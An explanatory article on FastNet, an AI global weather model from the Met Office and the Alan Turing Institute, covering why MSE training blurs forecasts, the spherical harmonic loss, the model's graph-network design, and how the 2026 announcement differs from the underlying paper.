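# FastNet and physically consistent AI weather forecasts from the Met Office and the Alan Turing Institute

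## What did the Met Office and the Turing Institute show in July 2026?

FastNet is an experimental AI model for global weather forecasting. The Met Office, the UK's national weather service, develops it with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. Many AI weather models have low average errors but produce forecasts that are smoother than real weather, with smeared cold fronts and weakened storms. In July 2026 the two organisations announced that they had reduced this problem in FastNet by changing the loss function, the measure of error that training minimises. The retrained model kept fronts and storms sharper, and its average error stayed close to that of the version with ordinary training.

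In *FastNet*, the journal paper behind the announcement, Dunstan, Strickson and colleagues (2026) tested three changes to the loss function, first separately and then together. They aimed to improve "physical consistency", meaning how well the scales, gradients and variables in a forecast agree with how the real atmosphere behaves. A forecast can improve in this sense without exactly obeying any physical law.

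### From partnership to announcement

The two organisations announced their partnership on 31 October 2023. According to the Met Office's *AI to take weather forecasting by storm* (2023), the researchers would first build a graph neural network, a type of AI model that passes information between linked points, and compare its forecasts with physics-based ones. They would then install it in the Met Office's supercomputing system to make such comparisons routine. The partners hoped to improve forecasts of extreme weather, such as exceptional rainfall and thunderstorms.

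The team's preprint of the FastNet paper, posted in September 2025, describes the experiments in full, and its abstract makes the same claims as the journal's in almost the same words. By May 2026 researchers could download FastNet v1.1, which combines all three changes. The Met Office and the Alan Turing Institute's *Model Card for FastNet-global* gives a spacing of about 104 km between grid points, far wider than a thunderstorm. The model also does not predict rainfall, so it is still some way from meeting the hopes of 2023.

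The paper appeared in *Artificial Intelligence for the Earth Systems* in 2026 (volume 5, issue 3). The Met Office made its announcement no later than 10 July 2026, when the trade magazine Meteorological Technology International reported it. The preprint had been public for about ten months by then.

### How computers forecast the weather

Every forecast of this kind starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's current state. Satellites, weather stations and aircraft supply measurements, but these leave gaps, which forecasting centres fill by combining the measurements with an earlier short-range forecast. Meteorologists call the result an analysis. *From observations to forecasts* (ECMWF, 2026) describes this procedure at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, where each analysis is the starting point for the next forecast.

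A physics-based model then calculates what happens next, a method called numerical weather prediction (NWP). The model divides the atmosphere into a grid and solves the equations of fluid motion in short time steps, which takes a supercomputer. It uses simplified formulas for processes too small for the grid. *Simulating weather and climate* (Belcher, 2026), by the Met Office's chief scientist, lists thunderstorms, cloud formation, turbulence at the ocean surface and the effects of cities among the difficult cases. The FastNet team uses the Met Office's operational global NWP model, the Global Model, as a benchmark.

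An AI weather model learns from past weather data how the atmosphere changes, instead of solving these equations. FastNet's training data come from ERA5, a reanalysis, meaning a reconstruction of past weather that ECMWF made by applying one consistent method to decades of old observations. ECMWF estimated each state of the atmosphere using observations from that time, so ERA5 is not a forecast.

During training, FastNet takes the state of the atmosphere at one time and predicts the state six hours later. The computer compares the prediction with ERA5, adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error, and repeats the process. To forecast further ahead, FastNet takes its own output as its next input, a procedure called rollout. Twelve steps give a forecast with a lead time of 72 hours. Lead time is the interval from the start of the forecast to the moment it describes. The team trained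 FastNet on ERA5 data for 1980 to 2020 and ran its main tests on 2022.

Once trained, FastNet can run on a single graphics processor, but it still depends on physics-based modelling in two ways. ECMWF used a physics-based model to build ERA5, the dataset FastNet was trained on, and FastNet needs an analysis to start from. In the Met Office's near-real-time trial, described in its *Artificial Intelligence for Numerical Weather Prediction*, that analysis comes from the Unified Model, the Met Office's own physics-based system.

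The loss function turns the difference between a forecast and the truth into a single number. The usual choice is the mean squared error (MSE):

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - t_i)^2$$

Here $f_i$ is the forecast value at grid point $i$, $t_i$ is the true value (for FastNet, the ERA5 value), and $N$ is the number of points. The FastNet team also weights some variables and heights more heavily than others. The usual accuracy score is the square root of the MSE, called the RMSE. It has the same units as the quantity being forecast, such as degrees or metres per second, and lower is better.

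Squaring gives large errors disproportionate weight. If a temperature forecast is wrong by 1°C at three places and by 5°C at a fourth, the squared errors are 1, 1, 1 and 25. The MSE is 7 and the RMSE is about 2.6°C, although the average error is only 2°C. The 5°C error accounts for almost nine-tenths of the total squared error. Training on MSE therefore favours cautious forecasts over bold ones that might be badly wrong, which leads to blurring.

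FastNet is a deterministic model, which means it produces one forecast from each starting state. Forecasting centres also run ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that differ slightly in their starting states or in the model itself. Forecasters can tell that the outlook is uncertain when the forecasts in an ensemble soon diverge, but a single forecast doesn't show this uncertainty.

### Three faults and a remedy for each

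Dunstan and colleagues targeted three common faults in deterministic AI weather models. The best known is blurring, the loss of small-scale variation in a forecast. To counter it, they used a spherical harmonic loss, which scores the strength of variation at each scale separately from its position, and so penalises a forecast for having too little fine detail, regardless of where that detail is placed.

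FastNet also produces mesh artefacts, unphysical patterns that follow the model's internal grid. They look like a honeycomb in maps of wind speed calculated from the pressure field. To suppress them, the team added gradient terms to the loss, which score how fast each field changes from place to place.

The remaining fault is that forecast winds are too weak. Weather models usually represent wind as an east–west part and a north–south part. When the direction is wrong, a slightly slower forecast wind can reduce the error in both parts, so training on MSE lowers forecast wind speeds. To correct this, the team scored speed and direction separately and gave speed extra weight.

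The team compared each change with baseline FastNet, which was trained with MSE alone. Dunstan and colleagues report that the spherical harmonic loss and the gradient terms could each make the RMSE slightly worse when used alone. The main result is that combining them left the average error very close to the baseline's, while the forecasts kept much more realistic amounts of small-scale variation.

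### How the announcement differs from the paper

The Met Office announced this result in *New research shows AI can produce trustworthy, physically realistic weather forecasts*. Tom Dunstan of the Met Office says there that training can "improve the representation of high-impact weather without compromising accuracy", and calls this "a major step toward operational grade AI forecasting". Scott Hosking of the Turing Institute describes FastNet as "embedding physics within machine learning". Kirstine Dale, the Met Office's chief AI officer, speaks of "a significant step forward for AI weather prediction". All three co-wrote the paper. The report in Meteorological Technology International follows the announcement closely and adds no outside opinion.

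The Met Office's announcement describes only one of the three changes, the spherical harmonic loss. It groups together tests on Hurricane Ian (2022) and Storm Ciarán (2023) as evidence for FastNet's approach. In the preprint, the team used Ian to examine the spherical harmonic loss, but used Ciarán to examine the gradient terms and then FastNet v1.1. Someone who read only the announcement would probably misattribute the Ciarán result to the spherical harmonic loss.

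The Met Office's account of accuracy is also misleading. It writes that "with this innovative approach to training" FastNet now performs comparably to the Global Model on measures such as RMSE. But the preprint shows that baseline FastNet, with none of the changes, already had a lower RMSE than the Global Model in almost every comparison. FastNet's accuracy on this measure therefore came from ordinary training. The new spherical harmonic loss added detail while raising the RMSE by only a few percent.

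The spherical harmonic loss also predates FastNet, although the Met Office says that FastNet tackles blurring "in a new way". Subich et al. (2025) introduced it in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* and used it to retrain GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind. By their measure, retraining improved the finest detail that GraphCast could usefully represent from 1,250 km to 160 km. The FastNet team tested the loss on a different model and added the gradient terms and the new treatment of wind.

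The announcement's main image shows ERA5 beside the original and updated versions of FastNet, with a caption that wrongly calls ERA5 "existing forecasting capability". ERA5 is a reanalysis, used here as the record of what actually happened. The image therefore shows how close two FastNet forecasts came to the reconstructed weather. It does not compare FastNet with the forecasts the Met Office already issues, so the caption could mislead readers about the whole result.

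The team is more cautious in the preprint and calls the results a proof of principle. Each change adds new settings to adjust, and the researchers did not search for the best values for the changes, individually or combined. They also cite studies in which training a model to produce a range of possible outcomes effectively removed the blur. In its announcement, the Met Office mentions neither the untuned settings nor those studies. Its only comment on ensembles is that they do not guarantee a realistic structure in each forecast.

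"Trustworthy" is the hardest word in the headline to support, because the experiments measured errors, scales of variation and the structure of storms, but did not test whether forecasters could rely on FastNet from day to day. The announcement says that FastNet is not yet operational, and Dale promises changes to operations only "when the weight of scientific evidence is clear". In a general article on its use of AI, the Met Office says that AI models "do not yet fully capture the underlying physics" and may therefore struggle with rare or extreme events.

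## Why do AI weather models blur their forecasts?

Training a model to minimise mean squared error encourages blur because much of the uncertainty in a forecast is about position. A model often cannot predict exactly where a storm will be in three days, and a faint, spread-out storm then has a lower expected error than a sharp one that might be in the wrong place.

### The double penalty

If a storm raises the wind by 10 m/s at ten grid points, a model might forecast the same storm over ten other points nearby. The forecast is then 10 m/s too low at the first ten points and 10 m/s too high at the other ten, so its squared errors add up to 2,000. A forecast with no storm would have a total of only 1,000, even though, unlike the misplaced storm, it wouldn't warn the region of strong winds.

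Meteorologists call this the double penalty. Dunstan and colleagues describe how, at long lead times, one experimental version of FastNet put the centre of Storm Ciarán well to the west of its true position, so the error counted twice. For physics-based models, the double penalty is mainly a nuisance in scoring. Subich et al. point out that a finer grid gives these models more small features to misplace, which can hide a real improvement. The problem is more serious for AI models because they learn from their scores.

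Now suppose the storm is equally likely to cross either group of ten points, and nothing in the starting state shows which. A sharp forecast for one group has a total squared error of 0 if it is right and 2,000 if it is wrong, an average of 1,000. A forecast of 5 m/s at all twenty points is off by 5 m/s at each point whichever way the storm goes, so its total is always 500. This forecast has half the expected error of the sharp one, even though it describes a wide, weak storm that cannot happen.

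The forecast with the lowest expected MSE is the average of the possible outcomes, which statisticians call the conditional mean. MSE therefore rewards a model for predicting the average of outcomes it cannot tell apart, as McGibbon, Arcomano and colleagues (2026) describe in *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5*. Switching to the mean absolute error, which does not square the errors, replaces the mean with the median, but the median is usually smooth too, as Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*.

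### How much blurring does MSE reward?

Subich et al. worked out the best amount of blurring for a single variable. Measure the variable as a departure from its average, in units that give the truth a variance of 1. Let $s$ be the spread of the forecast (its standard deviation) and $r$ its correlation with the truth. A forecast with $s = 1$ varies as much as real weather does. The expected error is then

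$$E[(f-t)^2] = E[f^2] + E[t^2] - 2E[ft] = s^2 + 1 - 2sr,$$

which is the same as

$$(s - r)^2 + (1 - r^2).$$

The term $1 - r^2$ depends only on how well the forecast follows the truth, so changing the forecast's spread cannot reduce it. The term $(s-r)^2$ is zero when $s = r$. So unless the forecast is perfectly correlated with the truth, its error is lowest when it varies less than real weather.

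Take a correlation of 0.6:

| Forecast spread $s$ | Share of real variance kept | Expected MSE |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 64% | 0.68 |
| 0.6 | 36% | 0.64 |
| 0.3 | 9% | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0% | 1.00 |

Blurring from $s = 1$ to $s = 0.6$ cuts the MSE by a fifth and removes 64% of the variance. It adds no information, since the correlation is 0.6 in every row with any variation. Multiplying each departure from average in the sharp forecast by 0.6 gives the best-scoring forecast. If the correlation were below 0.5, the sharp forecast would score worse than a forecast of average conditions everywhere.

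The discarded variance and the lowest possible error are both 0.64 because both equal $1 - r^2$, the share of the true variance that the forecast cannot predict. Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026) prove more generally, in *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, that a forecast that minimises MSE loses exactly the variance that the starting state leaves undetermined, whatever kind of neural network produces it.

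### Why small scales suffer most

A weather map contains features of many sizes, some easier to predict than others. To separate them, meteorologists treat the map as a sum of waves round the globe. The wavenumber is the number of waves that fit round the Earth, so the wavelength is roughly 40,000 km divided by the wavenumber. Wavenumber 10 corresponds to about 4,000 km, the scale of large weather systems, and wavenumber 100 to about 400 km.

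Two quantities then describe a forecast at each wavenumber $k$. The power spectrum, $P_k$, is the amount of variation at that scale, and the values for all scales add up to the total variance. Coherence, $C_k$, is the correlation between forecast and truth at that scale. They take the places of variance and correlation in the single-variable case. Because errors at different wavenumbers add up without cancelling, Subich et al. could write the MSE of a whole map as

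$$\text{MSE} = \sum_k \left[ P_k(f) + P_k(t) - 2\sqrt{P_k(f)\,P_k(t)}\;C_k \right].$$

Each term is the earlier formula again, multiplied by the true power at that scale. The error is smallest when the forecast's amplitude, as a fraction of the true amplitude, equals the coherence:

$$\sqrt{P_k(f)/P_k(t)} = C_k.$$

Power is amplitude squared, so at a coherence of 0.9 the best forecast keeps 81% of the power, and at 0.3 it keeps 9%.

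Coherence is usually lowest at small scales, partly because a given error in position affects a short wave more than a long one. Garg and colleagues show that if a forecast shifts a wave of amplitude $A$ and wavenumber $\ell$ by an angle $\Delta\theta$ around the globe, the mean squared error is $A^2[1 - \cos(\ell\Delta\theta)]$. For small shifts, this error grows with the square of the wavenumber. Leaving the wave out gives a mean squared error of $A^2/2$.

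The table applies their formula to a wave that is equally likely to lie 50 km to either side of its forecast position. The best amplitude is $\cos(\ell\Delta\theta)$ times the true amplitude, which is also the amplitude of the average of the two possible waves.

| Wavenumber | Wavelength | Error at full strength, compared with leaving the wave out | Best amplitude under MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8,000 km | 0.002 times | 99.9% |
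| 50 | 800 km | 0.15 times | 92% |
| 100 | 400 km | 0.6 times | 71% |
| 133 | 300 km | equal | 50% |
| 200 | 200 km | 2 times | 0% |

The formula is right, but Garg and colleagues draw two wrong numbers from it. They say that a 50 km shift produces 1,600 times as much error at wavenumber 200 as at wavenumber 5. That figure relies on the small-shift approximation where it no longer holds; the exact ratio is about 1,300. They also say that omitting a feature becomes the better choice once its position is uncertain by about half a wavelength, but the break-even point is a sixth of a wavelength. At half a wavelength, the forecast's peaks line up with the real troughs, and the error is four times that of leaving the wave out. The double penalty therefore applies at smaller position errors than they suggest, and the best response is to damp features gradually rather than switch suddenly from keeping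 them to dropping them.

Fine detail survives where it is predictable. Subich and colleagues found very little smoothing in GraphCast's forecasts of temperature two metres above the ground, which depends strongly on the height of the land, and the model receives that height as a fixed map. Rain loses much more detail. McGibbon and colleagues examined ACE2-ERA5, an MSE-trained climate model from the Allen Institute for AI. Its precipitation had only 36% of the power in the ERA5 data at wavenumbers 100 to 179, the finest scales on its grid.

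### Does this happen in real models?

Subich et al. tracked this blurring as a version of GraphCast with a 1° grid trained on MSE. They measured waves about 400 km long in the temperature at 850 hPa, a pressure level roughly 1.5 km above the sea. After a brief adjustment from random output, the amplitude of these waves closely tracked their coherence, as the formula predicts. The model learned how much to blur the waves well before it learned to predict them, so it smoothed them heavily at first and partly restored them as its predictions slowly improved.

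In the fully trained GraphCast, which has a finer 0.25° grid, fine detail was already too weak six hours into a forecast. By day five the model had lost a quarter of the power at wavenumber 32, or 1,250 km. The 1,250 km figure for GraphCast's finest useful detail comes from this 25% cut-off, which Subich et al. admit is somewhat arbitrary. Dunstan et al. found that baseline FastNet similarly loses power above about wavenumber 10, and that the loss grows with lead time.

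The best evidence that the loss function is responsible for the blurring comes from a control experiment by Subich et al. They had retrained GraphCast with their corrected loss, but the extra training alone might have sharpened its forecasts. So they retrained the original model twice more on the same schedule, once with MSE and once with mean absolute error. Both versions still smoothed fine scales too much, although mean absolute error gave somewhat sharper forecasts at intermediate scales.

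Garg and colleagues offer broader but weaker evidence. They ran ten AI weather models from 30 starting dates and compared the models' power spectra with ERA5's. After one day, most of the spectra were close to ERA5's. By day five, the seven models trained with MSE had lost small-scale power, with less than half remaining at around wavenumber 80 (500 km). By day 15, their power had fallen to half at about wavenumber 30 (1,300 km). The three models trained with other loss functions kept their fine detail.

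However, the models also differ in architecture, data and training schedule, and Garg and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of architecture and training in any single model. They also describe Pangu-Weather's finest detail after one day inconsistently, as too weak in one passage and too strong in another. The spectra fit their theorem, but testing its exact claim would require a separate measurement of how much variance was unpredictable.

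Forecasts blur even on a finer grid. *Varda-single-1.0* (2026) describes an MSE-trained model that forecasts Swiss weather at 1 km resolution. The model also weakens the peaks, most noticeably in rain and mountain winds, where the atmosphere is least predictable.

### Training on longer forecasts adds more blur

Training on single six-hour steps is usually only the first stage. FastNet's developers then fine-tune the model (train it further with smaller adjustments) on rollouts of several steps, reducing the average error over all of them. This makes long forecasts more accurate because the model learns to handle its own imperfect output as input. But weather is less predictable two or three days ahead than six hours ahead, so the forecast that minimises MSE at that range is smoother.

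In *Technical overview and architecture of the FastNet Machine Learning weather prediction model*, Daub, Dunstan and colleagues (2025) measured this trade-off in FastNet v1.0, an earlier version trained with MSE alone. They fine-tuned the 1° model on rollouts of two steps, then three, and so on up to twelve. At each stage they recorded the RMSE of 850 hPa temperature for forecasts from six hours to ten days ahead. To measure blurring, they compared the forecasts' power at scales between 200 and 2,000 km with ERA5's.

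Longer rollouts improved the long-range forecasts until training covered about seven steps, or 42 hours. After that, the error at three days began to rise and the errors at longer lead times roughly levelled off. Six-hour forecasts became slightly less accurate, since they were no longer the only target. Blurring increased as the rollouts lengthened, and much faster soon after the accuracy gains stopped. The team chose the seven-step version for its main results.

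The gains up to seven steps fit the theory, since each longer rollout lowered the error by smoothing the forecast more. The results beyond seven steps do not fit, because a model that minimised its error would stop blurring once more blur no longer helped. Daub and colleagues mostly attribute the later results to forecasts that had become too blurred to gain any more skill, but in one place they suggest that the training had failed. Seven steps is not a general limit, since their 0.25° model was still improving when they stopped fine-tuning it at seven steps.

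This matters for the later tests of the new loss functions because Dunstan and colleagues fine-tuned baseline FastNet on rollouts of up to twelve steps, well past the point where v1.0 had stopped gaining accuracy. If the same pattern held, their baseline was blurrier than it needed to be, and part of the improvement they report could have come from shorter rollouts. They also lengthened the first stage of training, so the v1.0 experiment is inconclusive for their baseline.

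The German weather service faced the same trade-off and chose differently. Göcke, Jacob and colleagues (2026) describe its global AI model, which entered full operational use in March 2026, in *AICON*. They fine-tuned a 52 km test version on 24-hour rollouts of eight three-hour steps. It had a lower RMSE than the service's physics-based model for many variables, but the fine-tuning had weakened variation at scales below 1,000 km. They left rollouts out of the training of the operational 13 km model. In one-day forecasts, that model has almost as much wind variation as the physics-based one at scales above 250 km, but it is still too smooth below that. Avoiding rollouts thus reduced the blur but did not remove it, as expected for a model still trained on MSE.

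### What would sharper forecasts cost?

Beucler and colleagues argue that smoothing is not necessarily a defect, because it helps models stay stable over long rollouts and predict large-scale weather well. Blurring is acceptable for someone who wants the smallest average error in a single forecast, but not for someone who needs the likely peak wind in a storm, because averaging removes the peaks first.

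The single-variable formula also shows how much sharpening a forecast increases its error. If a forecast keeps its correlation $r$ but regains its full spread, its MSE rises from $1 - r^2$ to $2 - 2r$, a factor of $2/(1+r)$. The increase is about 5% at a correlation of 0.9, 25% at 0.6, and close to 100% near zero, so it is largest at the least predictable scales.

Those small scales hold little of the atmosphere's total variation. According to Dunstan and colleagues, power falls roughly with the cube of the wavenumber between 5,000 and 1,000 km, so it drops to about an eighth each time the wavelength halves. While the large scales remain predictable, restoring the small ones should add only modestly to the total error. This is consistent with the few-percent increase in RMSE that the team measured when it retrained FastNet to keep fine detail.

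## How does FastNet make a forecast?

FastNet makes a forecast in six-hour steps, using the same trained neural network for each step. The network closely follows the design in *GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022). An encoder transfers the weather data from the forecast grid to a coarser internal mesh, a processor predicts how the weather will change, and a decoder transfers the prediction back to the grid.

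### The starting state

On an ordinary latitude–longitude grid, points get closer together towards the poles. Two points separated by 1° of longitude are 111 km apart at the equator but only 19 km apart at 80° north. FastNet uses a reduced Gaussian grid, which has fewer points on the circles of latitude nearer the poles, so the spacing stays roughly even. At about 1° resolution, this grid has about 40,000 points, compared with 65,000 on an ordinary grid. The reduction is larger at ERA5's full resolution of about 31 km, where Daub and colleagues count 542,080 points instead of 1,038,240.

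FastNet takes in 85 numbers at each point:

| Group | Quantities | Numbers per point |
|---|---|---|
| Upper air | Temperature, humidity, two wind components and geopotential (a measure of the height of a pressure level), each at 13 levels | 65 |
| Surface | Surface and sea-level pressure, temperature of the surface itself, temperature and dew point at 2 m, two wind components at 10 m | 7 |
| Known in advance | Land or sea, three measures of terrain, incoming sunlight, time of day and year, latitude and longitude | 13 |

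The 13 levels are at pressures of 50, 100, 150, 200, 250, 300, 400, 500, 600, 700, 850, 925 and 1,000 hPa. Pressure falls with height, so the levels range from near sea level (1,000 hPa) to about 20 km up (50 hPa). FastNet forecasts the 72 upper-air and surface numbers. It doesn't need to forecast the other 13 numbers, because they are either constant or easy to calculate for any date.

FastNet starts from a single atmospheric state, whereas GraphCast also uses the state from six hours earlier. Lam and colleagues found in early experiments that two states worked better than one. Daub and colleagues found that adding the earlier state to FastNet brought no benefit and required more computation.

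### From the grid to the mesh

The mesh begins as an icosahedron, a solid with 20 triangular faces and 12 corners, fitted inside the globe. Splitting every triangle into four adds a point in the middle of each edge and halves the distance between neighbouring points. The 1° version of FastNet splits the triangles five times, giving 10,242 points, called nodes, about 220 km apart.

The FastNet papers give different figures for this spacing. Daub and colleagues give 2.52° in their main text but about 2° in a caption and an appendix, and Dunstan and colleagues give about 2°. Both teams split the icosahedron five times, so they used the same mesh. The smaller figure fits the geometry, since neighbouring corners of an icosahedron are about 63° apart and halving that five times gives about 2°. It also agrees with *Scale-aware and spatially-localised optimisation of kilometre-scale MLWP models*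 (Chappell, Arana and colleagues, 2026), which describes a newer version of FastNet and gives a spacing of about 110 km after six splits.

The encoder links each grid point to its two nearest mesh nodes, so a node receives data from about eight grid points on average. A small neural network combines these data into 768 numbers per node. Training determines what the numbers represent, so they have no preset meaning such as temperature or wind. The mesh has a quarter as many points as the grid but holds nine times as many numbers at each, so the encoder reduces spatial resolution without reducing the total amount of data.

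### Sixteen rounds of message passing

A graph, in this sense, is a set of nodes joined by edges. A graph neural network updates the numbers at each node using information from the nodes it shares an edge with. In each round, FastNet first calculates a message for every edge and then updates every node:

$$m_{vu} = \psi(x_v,\, x_u,\, e_{vu}), \qquad x_u^{\text{new}} = x_u + \phi\Big(x_u,\, \sum_{v} m_{vu}\Big)$$

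Here $x_u$ and $x_v$ are the numbers stored at two neighbouring nodes, and $e_{vu}$ describes the edge between them, including its length and direction. The functions $\psi$ and $\phi$ are small neural networks. The sum adds the messages arriving at node $u$ from all its neighbours.

Within a round, the same $\psi$ and $\phi$ are used everywhere on Earth, so a pattern learned over the Atlantic also applies over the Pacific. The results can still differ from place to place because the inputs include terrain and latitude. Each of the 16 rounds has its own $\psi$ and $\phi$. Training checks only the state at the end of the six hours, so the rounds are not short time steps.

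Information crosses one edge per round. If the mesh had only its shortest edges, information would travel about 3,500 km in 16 rounds and would need around 90 rounds to reach the far side of the globe. A range of 3,500 km is enough for the wind, since a 50 m/s jet stream moves air about 1,100 km in six hours, but it is too short for the fastest pressure waves, which can cover more than 6,000 km in that time.

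FastNet therefore keeps the edges from every earlier stage of splitting, including the original ones, which are about 7,000 km long. According to Lam and colleagues' counts, this adds only a third to the number of edges in a mesh of this size. The 12 original corners then work like hub airports. Information can travel from any node to a hub in at most five hops along progressively longer edges, then to any other hub in at most three, and from there to its destination in at most five. The total is at most 13 hops, so 16 rounds are enough for any node to influence any other.

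### Back to the grid, and on to day ten

The decoder links each grid point to its three nearest mesh nodes and converts their numbers into 72 changes, one for each forecast quantity. FastNet adds these changes to the current state. If the temperature at a point is 12°C and the decoder gives −1.5°C, the forecast is 10.5°C. Much of the weather map looks similar six hours later, so the network only has to learn the difference. Daub and colleagues cite earlier work showing that predicting the change works better than predicting the full state at six-hour steps. However, the decoder has to fill in detail between widely spaced nodes, which can leave the mesh pattern visible in the forecast.

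Each further step starts from the 72 values forecast by the previous step and the 13 known inputs, updated for the new time. Forty steps make a ten-day forecast. No new observations enter during the rollout, so any error in one step becomes part of the starting state for the next.

FastNet needs little computing power by the standards of weather forecasting. Version 1.1 can even run without a graphics processor (GPU), according to the model card from the Met Office and the Alan Turing Institute. GraphCast, whose grid has about 26 times as many points as FastNet's, makes a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one specialised chip. ECMWF's physics-based model takes about an hour on 11,664 processor cores, according to Lam and colleagues, though it uses a finer grid and produces output more often.

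### How the team trained it

Training adjusts the internal numbers of all three parts together. For a forecast of $T$ steps, FastNet's standard loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{\tau=1}^{T}\sum_{j} s_j\, w_j \left(\hat{x}_j^{\,\tau} - x_j^{\,\tau}\right)^2,$$

averaged over grid points and training examples. The forecast value is $\hat{x}$, the ERA5 value is $x$, and $j$ runs over every variable at every level. The factor $s_j$ is the inverse of the variance of the variable's six-hour changes, so an error counts for more in a quantity that normally changes little. The factor $w_j$ sets priorities. For the upper air it is proportional to pressure, which gives the 1,000 hPa level 20 times the weight of the 50 hPa level. Temperature at 2 m has ten times the weight of any other surface variable.

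In pre-training, $T$ is 1. For v1.0, the team made 100 passes through about 61,000 six-hourly states from 1980 to 2021, which took 2.25 days on eight Nvidia A100 GPUs. Each GPU held a copy of the network and worked on two examples at a time. The computer combined the results from all eight GPUs to make each adjustment.

Fine-tuning raised $T$ from 2 to 12, with one pass through the data at each length and far smaller adjustments to the network than in pre-training. These 11 passes took 76 hours, longer than the 100 pre-training passes, because a long rollout runs the network many times per example and the computer must trace the error back through every run. The team selected the seven-step model, which needed only about a third of the 76 hours, judging by the number of steps.

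Models with finer grids take much more computation to train. The 0.25° version of FastNet v1.0 needed 24 GPUs for 5.75 days of pre-training and another 47 hours of fine-tuning. GraphCast, also at 0.25° but with 37 levels, took about four weeks on 32 of Google's chips. But Daub and colleagues report that the 1° version of FastNet v1.0 gave their best results when they compared forecasts on a common 1.5° grid.

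### Which FastNet?

The models in the loss-function paper have the same basic design as v1.0 but different training:

| | v1.0 (Daub and colleagues) | Loss-function models (Dunstan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Training years | 1980–2021 | 1980–2020, with 2021 for checks during development |
| Test year | 2022 | 2022 |
| Pre-training passes | 100 | 150 |
| Longest rollout in fine-tuning | 7 steps (42 hours) in the reported model | 12 steps (72 hours) |

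A difference in scores between v1.0 and v1.1 could therefore come from the longer training as well as the new loss. Baseline FastNet, which Dunstan and colleagues trained for this purpose, is the better comparison.

It is unclear, however, how many rollout steps were used to fine-tune the baseline. Dunstan and colleagues describe the spherical harmonic loss as an extra stage after 12-step fine-tuning, but according to the model card, the MSE fine-tuning of the released v1.1 used seven steps, and only the spherical harmonic stage went up to 12. If the baseline also stopped at seven, long rollouts did not make it unnecessarily blurry, and the comparison with the new loss is fairer than the paper's wording suggests.

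The team plans no further updates to the v1 code and is building v2 on Anemoi, a software framework for AI weather models. Chappell and colleagues used Anemoi for an experimental version that forecasts the globe at about 31 km and the UK at 1.5 km. All three parts of this version are graph transformers, which learn how much weight to give each incoming message instead of just adding the messages up. To save computing time, the team first trained it on a 100 km global grid, then moved to the finer grid, added the UK data, and finished with rollouts of 2 to 12 steps.

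### Does the architecture matter?

Dunstan and colleagues deliberately chose a conventional network. They argue that beyond some minimum standard, the architecture is "not the only, or even the most important, factor affecting performance", because very different designs produce competitive forecasts. Other factors they mention are the quality and quantity of the data, the training objective, and how efficiently the model uses computing power.

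Garg and colleagues agree, and found that ten AI models of different designs make many of the same errors. For geopotential at 500 hPa, the shared part grew from about half of the error variance after one day to about 60% after five. This is weak evidence about training because all ten forecasts began from the same ERA5 states, so errors in those states, or weather that no model could predict, would also produce shared errors. They also cite a more direct experiment, in which a simpler, two-dimensional version of Pangu-Weather with an improved training procedure had a lower RMSE than the original three-dimensional design. Subich et al. provide still stronger evidence, because they retrained GraphCast without changing its network.

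Daub and colleagues tried linking each of FastNet's mesh nodes to all grid points within a fixed distance, instead of linking each grid point to its two nearest nodes. At 1° this made little difference. At 0.25° it lowered the RMSE by about 2% for long forecasts and 5–10% for short ones, which is at least as large as the few percent by which the spherical harmonic loss raised the 1° model's RMSE. The architecture also produces the mesh patterns, although a change to the loss can suppress them.

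### Can equally accurate models differ in realism?

The case for changing the loss rests on the hypothesis that many different settings of the network's internal numbers give nearly the same MSE. Further training could then find a setting that produces more realistic forecasts with little increase in MSE. Researchers picture the loss as a landscape in which each location is one possible setting and the height is the error, so training moves downhill. Dunstan and colleagues suggest that the low ground may be fairly flat, or that separate low points may be joined by paths along which the error stays low, a property called mode connectivity.

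They also give the opposite possibility, that accuracy and realism unavoidably conflict and developers must choose between them for each use. Some conflict is certain for blurring, since blurring lowers MSE, but sharpening a forecast can raise MSE very little. If the hard-to-predict scales account for 4% of the total MSE, full sharpening at a correlation of 0.6 raises their own error by 25% but the total by only 1%. Two models can therefore have similar MSE and very different amounts of detail even if accuracy and realism do conflict, so the similar RMSE of baseline FastNet and v1.1 does not show that the hypothesis is correct.

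Flatness alone would not be enough either, since two settings might have the same error only because they produce the same forecasts. A direct test would be to change the baseline's internal numbers gradually into those of a retrained model, measuring error and realism along the way. Dunstan and colleagues report no such test. The hypothesis is more promising for the mesh patterns, because they are themselves errors and removing them need not make a forecast less accurate.

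Chappell and colleagues trained two versions of the newer FastNet with the same network, one using MSE and the other using a loss that scores variation by both scale and location. Against observations at UK weather stations, the MSE version generally had a slightly lower RMSE. But the other version had much more realistic small-scale variation, especially in wind and rain.

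## How does the new loss function keep small-scale detail?

The spherical harmonic loss removes the advantage that blurred forecasts have under MSE, because a model can no longer reduce the penalty for misplaced features by making them fainter. Subich et al. devised the loss at Environment and Climate Change Canada, the government department that includes the country's weather service, and call it adjusted mean squared error (AMSE). The FastNet team calls it the modified spherical harmonic (MSH) loss.

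### Separating strength from position

A forecast can go wrong at a given scale by having the wrong amount of variation or by having its features in the wrong places. Using the power $P_k$ and coherence $C_k$ defined earlier, Subich et al. rearrange the MSE at wavenumber $k$ to show the two errors separately:

$$\left(\sqrt{P_k(f)} - \sqrt{P_k(t)}\right)^2 + 2\sqrt{P_k(f)\,P_k(t)}\,(1 - C_k).$$

The amplitude term, on the left, is zero when the forecast and truth have equal power. The coherence term, on the right, is zero when their patterns match perfectly. But the coherence term also contains the forecast's amplitude, $\sqrt{P_k(f)}$, so a model can reduce the term just by reducing that amplitude.

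To stop this, Subich et al. replaced the product of the two amplitudes with the larger of the two powers:

$$\left(\sqrt{P_k(f)} - \sqrt{P_k(t)}\right)^2 + 2\max\big(P_k(f),\,P_k(t)\big)\,(1 - C_k).$$

When the forecast has less power than the truth, the larger power is the truth's, which the model cannot change. Reducing the forecast's power further increases the amplitude term without changing the coherence term. When the forecast has more power than the truth, adding power increases both terms. The loss for any given coherence is therefore lowest when the two powers are equal.

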